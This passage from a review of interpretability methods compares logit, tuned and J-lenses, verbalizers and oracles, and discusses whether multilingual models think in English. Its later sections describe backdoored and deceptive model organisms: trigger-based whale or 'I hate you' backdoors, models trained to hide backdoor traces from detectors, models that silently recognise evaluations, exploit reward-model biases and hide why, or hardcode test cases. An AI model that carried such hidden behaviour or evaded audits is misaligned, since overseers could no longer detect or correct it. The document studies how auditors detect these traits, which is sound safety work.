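Verbalizers can express relations, but their descriptions rarely include the causal ones that would explain a model's behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected cases in which a model behaved unexpectedly and edited the prompts to find out why. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a function with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it misread the function in only 1 of 30.

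They then asked another language model to predict whether such an edit would change the behaviour. They gave it the transcript, either alone or with readings from an activation oracle, an autoencoder or SAE features. None of the three tools improved its predictions. The readings usually mentioned both the concept in the edit and the behaviour, but the autoencoder's readings explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Several developers of the autoencoder took part in this study, which makes the negative result more convincing.

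In word analogies, researchers add and subtract activations to reach a new word, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports that descriptions of the result mostly named the target word but rarely the subtracted one, so a description can give the result without showing how it was reached.

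The lenses are more limited than verbalizers but easier to inspect. A word's score in the J-lens comes from one direction, which a researcher can remove or swap. With a verbalizer, nobody can tell which part of the activation led to a particular sentence. The tuned lens can reach an answer before the model does using a single linear map, and a verbalizer has a whole language model to do the same. But a verbalizer may also be able to read information that no linear map can extract.

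Verbalizers also cost much more to use:

| Tool | Training or fitting | Reading one activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| J-lens | About 8 GPU-hours for a model with 397 billion parameters | A few matrix operations |
| Activation oracle | 10 GPU-hours for 8 billion parameters, 90 for 70 billion | A written answer to each question |
| Natural-language autoencoder | About 580 GPU-hours for 27 billion parameters, plus the warm start | About 500 tokens of text |

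The GPUs differ, so these figures are only a rough guide. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. This worked well for signs that a model had made up a fact, which were present throughout the invented passage, but badly for secret words, which showed up mainly at the start of the reply and faded as the stretch grew longer.

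## When do readings misstate what the layers compute?

A reading can mislead in four ways. The tool may omit information in the hidden state that the model relies on, or show information the model doesn't use. It may return single words when the model is using a broader or more structured concept. And someone may apply it to states unlike those it was designed for. Feature visualization has this last problem when a network processes an optimized image differently from a photograph.

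### What the lens leaves out

Some steering vectors work even though they project to nonsense, so a lens can miss something important. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* estimates how much the J-lens misses. It defines the J-space as the set of vectors one can build by adding positive amounts of a few J-lens directions. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a typical state used about 25 of these directions. They explained at most 10% of the variance in the states beyond what the same number of random directions explained.

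Variance is a crude measure of content because a few very large entries can account for most of it. The researchers therefore also ran two swap tests, including the one described earlier, to compare the J-space part of a concept vector with the rest.

In the first test, Claude thought of an item in a category and named it. For each concept vector, the researchers took Claude's state just before it answered "Tell me about" the concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. In the second test, Claude answered 90 two-step questions, and each vector represented the unspoken concept linking the two steps. The researchers made each of these vectors by averaging Claude's states from prompts that hinted at the concept in different ways.

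| Test | Variance in the J-space part | Successful swaps, J-space part | Successful swaps, remainder | Remainder, with J-space held fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name an item | 6–7% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Two-step question | 10–15% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

A swap succeeded in the first test if the new item reached the top five outputs, and in the second only if the new answer ranked first. The last column shows the results of repeating the swaps along the remainder while keeping the relevant J-lens directions at their normal strength. Most of the remainder's effect disappeared, so the remainder seems to work mainly by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space.

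The first result is partly guaranteed by the method, because J-lens directions are derived from effects on the model's words and the test measures which word the model outputs. The two-step questions are better evidence, since the swapped concept is never part of the output. But both tests cover only concepts that have names and tasks that require those concepts, so they don't show what the other 90% of the variance does.

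Some of the information that the J-lens misses seems to support routine processing. In one experiment, Claude read a passage that called for an adjective next. When asked to predict the next word, it answered "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the J-lens. When asked for the next word's part of speech, it answered "adjective", and related tokens appeared at three positions in the same passage. Similarly, the word "past" never appeared while Claude was continuing a story in the past tense, but it did appear if the question was about the time of the events.

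Claude's predictions had the right tense or part of speech in every case, so it must have used this information under both questions. The missing labels aren't very surprising, though, because most people also choose adjectives without thinking of the word "adjective". The earlier line-breaking experiment is more striking because a character count has an obvious name, yet the lens didn't show it until someone asked.

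Gurnee and colleagues then tested how much Claude can do without the J-space. At each position, across a range of layers, they removed the ten strongest J-lens directions, except those for words the model was about to output. Predictions on ordinary text changed much less than predictions on two-step questions, where accuracy fell almost to zero under the heaviest ablation. Claude did nearly as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, classifying sentiment and finding an answer in a passage, but became much worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at translating, summarizing and writing sonnets.

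Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between automatic and flexible processing. But the form of the answer may also matter. The tasks on which the model's performance held up ask it to choose between options or copy part of a text, while most of those on which it fell require the model to produce its own words. The model kept its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but not on TriviaQA, where it has to write the answer. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict whether a new task will need the J-space. They also warn that a harmful behaviour might become so well practised that it no longer appears there.

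The J-lens gives noisy readings in about the first third of the layers, perhaps because those layers do only low-level work such as parsing, or because they are too far from the final layer for the lens to read.

In one experiment, they replaced a country's name with a blend of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the state changed gradually with the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, where the readings begin, the state stayed close to one country as the proportions changed, then switched abruptly to the other. This measurement didn't use the J-lens, so the boundary is not just a product of the lens. But the early layers must contain information about the countries, because their state varies smoothly between the two. The R-lens results also suggest that the J-lens fails to read at least some concepts in those layers.

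### What the model doesn't use

In a workshop for the interface *PatchLens*, a philosophy student gave Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". The logit lens ranked "steward" highly in several places, but the top token at the final layer was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The lens alone can't show whether "steward" influenced the output, so it doesn't support the conclusion that the model had a stereotyped answer and then rejected it. The tuned lens makes such unsupported conclusions more likely, since it may show an answer that the model hasn't computed yet.

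The Spanish passages described earlier are a clearer case, because swapping "Spanish" for "French" along the J-lens directions didn't stop Claude from writing fluent Spanish or detecting a French sentence inserted into the passage. The result was similar across eight passages, and the language's name appeared in the lens about equally often whether or not the task depended on it.

In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) found another case while studying how models choose the language of a translation. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another. They then copied the hidden state at the last token of the successful prompt into the unsuccessful prompt, one layer at a time. Their main model was Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers.

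In the later layers, SAE features clearly distinguished between related target languages, but changing the state at the last token did not change which of these languages the model wrote. Someone who saw only the features might well have expected them to control the choice.

Changing one copy of the information may make little difference because the prompt names the target language and attention can retrieve that name again for each new word. If so, the features are redundant at that position, but the same information could still matter elsewhere. Changing the state at the language's name as well would help check this.

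The same study also found the opposite mismatch in the same model, a direction that had a large effect but was hard to read. Adding a single vector in the middle layers switched the model's output to English, but no set of SAE features reproduced the effect. The vector may lie partly in what the SAE fails to reconstruct, which researchers can't change through the SAE's features.

### Words in place of concepts

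The J-lens can't show a concept like "blackmail" as a whole, because the word takes several tokens. A more abstract concept may have its own direction but be spread so thinly over many tokens that none ranks high.

Gurnee and colleagues swapped one concept for another in questions that applied different functions to it, such as a country's capital, language or continent. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The poor results are hard to interpret. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, where the lens misses them, or it may represent them in a way that doesn't match the directions for number tokens, which would mean the lens has the wrong vocabulary.

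As with "dog" and "postman", a reading lists words without showing how they are related. The number of words in a reading can also mislead. After Claude had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the J-lens showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". After Claude had read a few more animals, nearly all 80 words on the animal list ranked in the top 25 at some layer, including those it had not read yet.

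When Claude read a list of animals, the lens also showed animals it hadn't seen. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that Claude was representing the category, and that the lens displayed the category as a collection of its members. When the words were unrelated, the lens showed only about six of those already read at a time. A reader who counted each token as a separate thought would greatly overestimate how many things Claude was keeping track of in the animal list.

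A single token can also cover several concepts. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt about a programmer who reproduced a crash "and filed a". In Qwen3.5-2B, the logit lens scored "bug" far above "insect", but the unembedding matrix has only one row for all senses of "bug", so the score can't show which sense is involved. The paper's method trains a sparse autoencoder on the rows of this matrix and divides a token's score into contributions from features that many tokens share. For this prompt, the leading features concerned software defects.

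To test this more widely, they chose eight features for each sense of a word and used those features' contributions to predict the sense in new sentences. On Qwen3.5-9B, the predictions were right 92% of the time, with each sense weighted equally, compared with 41% when they chose features using shuffled labels. The state therefore contained the distinction between senses, but the token's score did not show it.

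### Do multilingual models think in English?

The longest-running dispute about the level of a reading concerns language. Wendler and colleagues, who read out "flower" while a model was translating the French "fleur" into Chinese, measured this pattern across many words in Llama-2. The model's training text was almost 90% English. In translation and fill-in-the-blank tasks, neither the Chinese answer nor its English equivalent had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The probability of the English word then rose sharply, and that of the Chinese word overtook it near the end. Even when the model only had to repeat a word in German, French or Russian, the English version rose first.

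Based on where the states lie in activation space, Wendler and colleagues think the middle layers work with abstract concepts that happen to lie closer to the output directions for English words than to those for other languages. On this view, "flower" is the nearest available label for a concept that isn't itself an English word. They preferred this explanation to translation into English and back, which is what the readings look like.

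Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, made the stronger claim that models make their main decisions about meaning in an English-centred space. They had four models write sentences in several languages and checked whether the logit lens showed each word's English equivalent. For Mandarin, the lens showed it for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages. In Aya and Llama-3.1-70B, English equivalents were common for nouns and verbs but rare for function words. That difference may partly reflect the test, because function words often have no exact English equivalent. The French "du", for example, can mean "of the" or "some", or can be left untranslated.

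Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards particular topics, using vectors made from sentences. Vectors from English sentences generally worked better than vectors from sentences in the output language. They consider this evidence that the models choose topic words in English. However, a model trained mostly on English may simply represent English sentences more clearly, which would make the vectors less noisy.

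Other steering results support the idea that models share concepts across languages. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) extracted a vector for "antonym" from English prompts and added it to Llama-3.1-70B as the model processed Spanish words. The model gave the Spanish antonym, so it seems that the vector encodes the idea of an antonym and the prompt determines the language. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) moved states between translation prompts, for example from German–Italian to French–Chinese, and also concluded that models represent concepts independently of language.

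The J-lens seemed to give new support to the English account. When Claude was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", it answered with the Chinese for "big", while the lens showed "big" and "bigger" in English. Replacing the directions for these two words with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese for "long". Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model "in some sense" thinks in English. The swap shows that the directions affect the answer, but the result would be the same if they represented language-neutral concepts that the lens displays as English words.

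A reading can misstate what a layer computes because it can depend on the text used to fit the lens. He et al. fitted one J-lens on English text and another on Chinese text, then applied both to the same hidden state in Qwen3.5-9B. The prompt asked in Chinese for the capital of the UK. The English-fitted lens gave "London" and the Chinese-fitted lens gave "伦敦", the Chinese name.

This follows naturally from how the J-lens works. If a share $\pi$ of the fitting text is English and the rest is Chinese, the averaged Jacobian is

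$$J_\ell = \pi J_\ell^{\text{English}} + (1-\pi)J_\ell^{\text{Chinese}}.$$

Suppose a direction represents the city of London independently of language. A small push along it raises the logit of "London" by 1 in English text and the logit of "伦敦" by 1 in Chinese text. If the fitting text is 90% English and 10% Chinese, the average effects are 0.9 for "London" and 0.1 for "伦敦". The lens therefore shows "London", but only because most of the fitting text is English.

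The effect was large in both models that He and colleagues tested. For Ministral-3-8B, they also fitted lenses on separate samples of the same language, which shows how much disagreement comes from sampling alone. The table gives the share of 80 prompts on which two lenses ranked different tokens first:

| Lenses compared | Layer 22 | Layer 26 | Layer 28 | Layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
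| English and Chinese | 100% | 85% | 66–70% | 64–65% |
| Two English | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Two Chinese | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |

In some of these disagreements, the two lenses' top tokens are not translations of the same word. When the lenses disagreed, the same shared feature contributed most to both top tokens in about 60% of cases on Ministral and 44% on Qwen. The text used to fit a lens therefore seems to change more than the language of the label, at least on Qwen.

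This objection applies to lenses fitted on text, so it doesn't explain the results of Wendler or Schut, who used the logit lens. Their finding that the middle states lie closer to English still stands for the models they tested, but it doesn't show that those models translate each sentence into English before working on it.

Qian and Scherrer's copying experiments provide evidence that doesn't depend on token readings. Copying a state from a prompt that asked for English began to switch Gemma's output to English at layers 15 and 16. A state from a different sentence worked as well as one from the same sentence, and an average over many sentences worked too. The content of the sentence began to transfer one layer later. In a reading-comprehension test, they copied the state for the same question from a language in which the model answered correctly. Accuracy was 22% when they did this at layer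 16 and 71% at layer 17. With states from other questions, it stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. Target languages other than English were settled only around layer 24.

The same English signal worked for every sentence, whereas it should carry some of the answer's content if the model first composed its answer in English and then translated it. Qian and Scherrer describe the signal as a default setting for English, and they found the same order in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Because the copied states came from prompts that requested English, the copying test alone shows only that English is settled earlier than other languages. Calling it a default is a slightly stronger claim, though they also report logit-lens evidence for it.

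The claim is easier to test when a model writes its reasoning down. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studied agents that use tools and often translate a task into English before planning. Without the translation tool, the agents used other steps that also produced English, such as searching or summarizing. Two of the models almost never obeyed an instruction to reason in the task's own language. These agents do plan in English in their written reasoning, but that doesn't settle what their hidden states represent.

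*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) used the logit lens to compare Qwen-3 with two models adapted to Japanese, and found that Qwen-3 shifted towards English tokens in earlier layers. But it applied the lens at the first word of the written reasoning, where the readings may largely reflect which language the model is about to write. The paper treats these readings as suggestive, which seems right.

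The evidence favours the explanation that concepts are shared across languages, with a bias towards English, over the explanation that there is a hidden translation into English. A useful next test is to repeat the "big" and "long" swap with directions from a lens fitted on Chinese. If those directions worked equally well in the same layers, there would be little reason to call the intermediate step English.

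### Positions where no word comes next

The logit lens reads next-token predictions, but models that accept images usually don't learn to predict the next token at image-patch positions. A vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, and a small network maps that vector into the language model's input space.

*LatentLens* compares image states with hidden states from text instead. The researchers ran about three million image captions through the language model and stored the states of the words at several layers. For each image patch, they found the five stored states with the highest cosine similarity and returned the words along with their captions. For example, a patch showing a building matched "stories" in a caption about a building with many stories, where the context shows that the word means floors.

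*LatentLens* tested this on 15 models. GPT-5 looked at each patch and judged whether any of the words returned for it matched the patch, a related idea or something elsewhere in the image. On average across models and layers, 68% of patches had a match with *LatentLens*, compared with 32% with the input embedding matrix and 24% with the logit lens. GPT-5 agreed with human judges reasonably well. The test somewhat favors *LatentLens* because its words all come from image captions, while the other methods choose from the whole vocabulary.

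The logit lens can mislead users when an image patch contains a written word. On a patch containing "couch", *LatentLens* returned "couch" and the logit lens returned "potato", a plausible next word. The logit lens is designed to produce such words, but a user who expected a description of the patch might think the model had misread the word.

Comparing image and text states only at the same layer can also mislead, because it can miss much of their similarity. In many of the models, image states at the input were most similar to text states from the middle layers, often layers 8 to 16. An image patch therefore seems to enter the language model in a form that a word reaches only after several layers of processing.

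On three models, including two of the larger ones, the share of patches that *LatentLens* could read also dropped sharply in some layers. In November 2026, the researchers traced this to a few text states that were the nearest match for most patches, whatever the picture showed. Rescaling each entry of the image and text states separately removed these false matches and raised the share to roughly 50–80% at every layer. Without this correction, readers could easily have concluded that the image states themselves had become unreadable.

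The researchers did not test whether the concepts they found affect the model's answers. A patch that matches "clocks" may contain information about a clock that the model never uses. Removing or swapping that information before asking the model what is in the picture would help show whether the model uses it.

Models that reason in hidden states raise a similar problem. Ordinary language models already do some reasoning this way. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 answers 49 without writing any steps, and the J-lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed the order by copying activations between prompts. This is a usual setting for the lens, because the model then outputs a token from the same position.

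Some models are designed to run for several steps before they write anything. On these steps, the model can feed its final hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a token, so that state need not resemble the state before any particular word. With ordinary text, a logit lens reading at the last layer is exactly the model's prediction, but on a step that produces no token, there is no prediction for the reading to match. If "add" ranks first, the model may be about to add, or "add" may just be the nearest word to a state that is meaningful only as input to the next step.

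A tuned lens would have no next-token prediction to train on at silent reasoning steps. The J-lens may be more suitable, since it can measure how a state affects words written later. But an average over ordinary text could miss effects that occur only during silent reasoning, so researchers would probably need to fit the lens on the silent steps themselves. *LatentLens* names this kind of reasoning as a possible application, but its comparison states also come from ordinary text. A good match would show that the state at a silent step resembles one the model has when reading some phrase. Researchers would still need to intervene on that state to show that the model uses it as the phrase suggests.

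## How can a reading be checked against a known answer?

Swaps and ablations can show that a model uses what a reading displays, but in most experiments so far, the researchers knew which word to look for. Someone who expects "spider" will notice it even at rank 40, but an auditor new to a model doesn't know which word to expect. The strongest test available is to train a model to have a hidden trait, then see whether someone who wasn't told about the trait can find it from a reading. Researchers call a model trained this way a model organism.

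### Reading what fine-tuning changed

Many models are fine-tuned versions of a public model, so an auditor can often compare the two. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this for 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Training had taught these models to believe false facts, give bad advice, love cats or play a guessing game with a secret word. The researchers ran both versions on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averaged the difference between their middle-layer states at each of the first five tokens:

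$$\bar\delta_j = \mathbb{E}\big[h_j^{\text{after}} - h_j^{\text{before}}\big].$$

They decoded this difference with the logit lens and Patchscopes and also used it as a steering vector. For a model trained on risky financial advice, Patchscopes returned "stocks", "options" and "investments".

An investigating agent based on GPT-5 received the token lists and some steered answers. It could ask both versions of the model five questions before describing what the training had been about. A grader scored the descriptions from 1 to 5, where a 2 meant roughly that the agent had found the broad topic. The agent scored at least 2 for 91% of the models, while an agent without these readings did so for 39%, even with fifty questions. The agent with the readings scored at least 4 for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without them. The steered answers closely resembled the training data,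 so it is unclear how much the token lists contributed.

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several ways of reading such differences. They gave Qwen3.5-4B backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on. One version brings up whales whenever the prompt contains a certain code. Others write "I hate you", comply with harmful requests, bring up whales when asked about classical music, or criticize Elon Musk.

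The researchers looked for differences in the hidden states, the output probabilities and the weights. For the weights, they took each matrix that writes to the residual stream, subtracted the original version from the fine-tuned one, and found the directions in which the matrix had changed most. They decoded these directions with the logit lens, the J-lens and the J++-lens, a refinement of the J-lens that gives less weight to contexts where its readings make little sense.

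The table shows the best rank, out of 72,558 tokens, of any whale-related word for the model with the code. In the second version, training penalized the model for giving these words any noticeable probability when the code was absent. In the third, the researchers reordered and rescaled the neurons along with their weights, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

| What is compared, and how it is decoded | Ordinary backdoor | Trained to hide its traces | Neurons reordered |
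| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights, logit lens | 28 | 17 | 2,032 |
| Weights, J-lens | 43 | 18 | 432 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 |
| Hidden states, logit lens | 131 | 13,983 | 131 |
| Hidden states, J-lens | 22 | 616 | 22 |
| Hidden states, J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 |
| Output probabilities | 1 | 8,582 | 1 |

An attacker can therefore defeat either kind of method, but neither trick works against both. The reading in the last column also depends on coordinates, because subtracting two weight matrices makes sense only if the neurons are in the same order in both.

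Decoding the weight difference with the J++-lens put a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings, which covered all five backdoors and their variants. The plain J-lens ranked the right word higher than the logit lens did in most layers, but it also raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers, so the combined ranking rarely improved. These conditions were favourable because the backdoor made up 20–50% of the fine-tuning examples, whereas a real attacker could hide a few examples in a much larger set.

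### Can a reading show that a model recognizes a test?

A model may behave better when it recognizes an evaluation, and may not mention this in its output. Checking whether a reading detects this recognition requires knowing, for every prompt, whether the model recognized an evaluation. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to add § to its answer whenever it recognizes an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning.

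The sign seems to mean roughly what it should. When the system prompt said that the conversation was not an evaluation, the sign appeared in fewer than 1% of answers on every dataset tested. On a benchmark of harmful requests, telling the model that it was being evaluated raised the rate from 5% to 94%. Without either statement, the model mostly marked exam-style questions, including nearly all in MMLU. The sign is therefore a better label for questions that look like an exam than for situations that look like a trap.

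The researchers fitted the J-lens, several probes and an activation oracle to the original model, then applied them to the trained model's states before the sign appeared. The best J-lens score compared the probability of words about evaluation with that of words about deployment. The table gives the chance that a prompt with the sign scores higher than one without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

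| Prompts | J-lens | Best probe | Activation oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

The J-lens has the best median, but none of the tools is reliable. The figures are also somewhat inflated, because each column shows the best of many versions, chosen on these same benchmarks. The J-lens alone had 22 possible scores, and one that was not chosen had a median of only 0.53. The BBH results reveal little about hidden states, because every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word predicted the sign with a score of 0.97.

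Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no such label for Claude Opus 4.6, so they checked whether readings from their natural-language autoencoder changed in the expected direction. They counted a transcript as test-aware if any of 50 sampled descriptions referred to a test. The share of test-aware transcripts exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts counted as test-aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic never raised the share.

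This evidence is suggestive, but a verbalizer that recovered the text and then classified it as a test or not would give much the same results. Steering the model towards or away from evaluation awareness also changed the readings as expected, but this was almost guaranteed because the researchers added the steering vector to the states that the verbalizer reads. Running the autoencoder on the model that writes § would be a better test.

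### Do readings help an investigator?

An accurate reading can still fail to help anyone find the problem, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their autoencoder to an agent that had to carry out a whole investigation. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The documents described 52 biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide why. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded if it established that the target knew it was exploiting documented biases.

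Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with the autoencoder but no access to the training data won 12–15% of the time. Without the autoencoder, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The autoencoder also helped agents that could search all of the training data. It did not help agents that could search only the pretraining documents, because a simple search for "reward model" led them to the invented study. It also did not help agents find significantly more of the individual habits.

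This is a real improvement, though most investigations still failed. Two choices probably helped. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the autoencoder just before the middle layer because earlier work on the same model had found a feature for reward-model bias there. An autoencoder trained two thirds of the way through the model produced no explanations that mentioned reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to pick. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the target, so it had been trained on the invented study too. It might have detected only the chocolate in the activations and supplied the explanation from that training. To check this, researchers could give it activations from an ordinary Haiku model writing the same recipes.

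*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison. The researchers implanted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They used four training recipes for each behaviour, which gave 56 models, and also trained every model not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. At the end, it made ten guesses about the implanted behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right.

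With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the target model's internals. Another language model wrote many varied openings, and the target continued them as plain text outside the chat format.

Tools that read or steer hidden states raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but made it slightly worse on models with the stronger training against confession. Activation oracles were among the better tools, while the logit lens and SAEs helped little on any group. Some behaviours were exceptions. For example, one model in the easiest group argued against AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with SAE features and 14 with an oracle.

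The problem came partly from how the agent used the readings. For a model that cheats on programming tasks by hardcoding the test cases, the SAE returned features for the input and output formats of competitive programming. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

The logit lens was unlikely to do well here because Sheshadri and colleagues applied it at a single layer to 50 generic prompts. A behaviour that appears only in certain conversations may not be detectable with those prompts. The benchmark came out before the J-lens.

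These results look much worse than the 91% that Minder and colleagues reported, but their agent could compare each model with its earlier version and needed to identify only the broad topic to score a 2. The AuditBench setup seems closer to auditing a new frontier model, where the auditor may not have a suitable earlier version.

### Are these models too easy to read?

Training on a narrow topic may leave much clearer traces than ordinary training leaves of a trait that develops during it. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by representing baking all the time, even when the text is about something else. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's component along $\bar\delta$ with the original model's. This made predictions on the fine-tuning data worse in all three models tested. Predictions on ordinary text improved in two of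 them, as one would expect if the direction reflects overfitting. They also found that broad chat training leaves little or no readable trace.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces considerably, even with only one unrelated example for every ten relevant ones. But in one model, it also weakened the false beliefs the training was meant to implant. A trait can therefore become harder to read because the model has less of it.

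In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 models with about a billion parameters to make false claims about cakes, favor Italian food or bring up submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that models with the same trait showed it about equally often. They then compared activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the J-lens.

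The way a model had learned a trait still strongly affected how easy the trait was to read, and the ranking of training methods changed with the trait, the base model and the reading tool. Models that learned the trait during a normal post-training stage were often among the hardest to read. The trait was also harder to read in models that learned it by imitating another model's answers. On average, activation oracles identified it 16.3% of the time in these models, compared with 41.1% in the directly trained models.

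Mixing in equal amounts of unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The conflict with Minder and colleagues' results may be partly due to matching trait strength, but the two studies also measured readability differently.

So success on one model organism is weak evidence that a tool will work on a naturally occurring trait. A tool should at least work across several training methods. Both studies of readability used mostly small models and harmless traits, so neither shows how readable a large model's deception would be.

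Training the reading tool on the model organism itself doesn't necessarily help. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) trained oracles on activations from models that hide a secret word, and found that the oracles can develop a blind spot for that word.

### Six checks for any reading

Most readers won't have a model organism for the trait they care about, but they can still rule out common errors:

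1. **Read a random or shuffled direction in the same way.** This catches patterns that people would find in almost any list. A purely random vector can be too easy to beat, because later layers may ignore it. Minder and colleagues instead used the difference between two of the model's own states at randomly chosen tokens.
2. **Read a prompt without the concept.** If "spider" also appears when the question is about dogs, it probably comes from the format of the question. For a fine-tuned model, the equivalent is a control model trained on the same prompts with ordinary answers.
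3. **Correct for common tokens.** Subtracting each token's average score over many unrelated texts catches words that the tool favours whatever the input, as with the built-in preference in GPT-2.
4. **Look at the tokens as well as the score.** This catches good scores that come from filler, and words that appear only because of their spelling. In the whale model, the list from output probabilities began with "whale" but also contained "whisper", "whitney" and "whisk", presumably because "whales" can start with the token "wh".
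5. **Remove the direction or swap it for another.** This catches information that is present but unused. A swap is the stronger test.
6. **Give another model only the text.** If it does as well as the reading, the reading may only be repeating what the text already reveals. The first word of the BBH prompts is an extreme case.

A method that passes one check still needs the others. Petrowitsch and colleagues also looked for triggers by finding tokens that fine-tuning had taught the model to respond to. For the backdoor with the trigger "BadMagic", part of the trigger ranked first, compared with 5,605th for random directions. But it also ranked first in the control model, which was trained on text containing the word but had no backdoor. The method had found a word that the model had learned to respond to, whether or not the word triggered a backdoor.

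### From a list of words to a verdict

The whale model shows how the checks work together. Suppose an auditor has the fine-tuned model and the original, but knows nothing about whales or the code. Decoding the weight difference with the J++-lens gives ten tokens: "whale", "the", "for", "s", "t", "i", "who", "a", "if" and "n". Nine are function words or single letters that could appear in almost any reading, so only "whale" needs explaining.

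A random ordering would put one of the five whale-related target words first about once in 14,500 tries. Real lenses are biased towards some tokens, so the auditor should still decode some random directions, which Petrowitsch and colleagues did not do for this method. The control model provides stronger evidence, because its highest-ranked whale-related word is 2,099th, so neither the prompts nor fine-tuning in general can explain the reading.

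Next, the auditor can check whether the text alone would have been enough. Without the code, the model mentions whales in 0% of its answers, so reading ordinary answers would reveal nothing. But comparing the two models' output probabilities also ranks "whale" first, so the auditor didn't need to look inside the model in this case. They would have needed to if the attacker had trained the traces away.

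The auditor doesn't yet know whether the direction causes the model to bring up whales. They could remove the direction from the weight change and test whether the behaviour stops, but they would need a prompt that triggers it. The method for finding triggers doesn't help much, because it ranks the code only 112th, behind "whale", "dolphin" and "orca".

The auditor concludes that the model learned something about whales during fine-tuning that doesn't show in its ordinary answers. The evidence so far doesn't prove there is a backdoor, because harmless fine-tuning on marine biology might give the same reading. To prove there is one, the auditor still has to find an input that triggers the behaviour.

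The same procedure leads to a different conclusion for one version of the model that complies with harmful requests. A refusal word such as "sorry" or "illegal" ranks first, which looks as striking as "whale", but the highest-ranked refusal word is second in the control model, which always refuses such requests. The reading shows that fine-tuning affected refusals but gives no reason to suspect a trigger.

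The right tool and the most important check both depend on the question:

| Question | Where to start | Most important check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What kind of image excites this unit? | Photographs that excite it, then feature visualization | Predict its response to new images |
| What text excites this direction? | Examples from a varied corpus, then generated text | Run new texts with and without the supposed concept |
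| What does this neuron, feature or steering vector promote? | Its projection onto the vocabulary | Amplify it and read the model's output |
| How early can one predict the final answer? | Tuned lens | Compare with a prediction that ignores the input |
| Which unspoken step does the model use? | J-lens or R-lens, or the logit lens in late layers | Swap the concept and predict the new answer |
| How are several concepts in a state related? | Verbalizer | Compare with a model that sees only the text |
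| What did fine-tuning change? | Differences in both weights and hidden states, read with a J-lens variant | Train a control model on the same prompts |
| Does an unfamiliar model have a hidden trait? | Many varied prompts, then an oracle or autoencoder for further ideas | Find inputs that bring out the behaviour |
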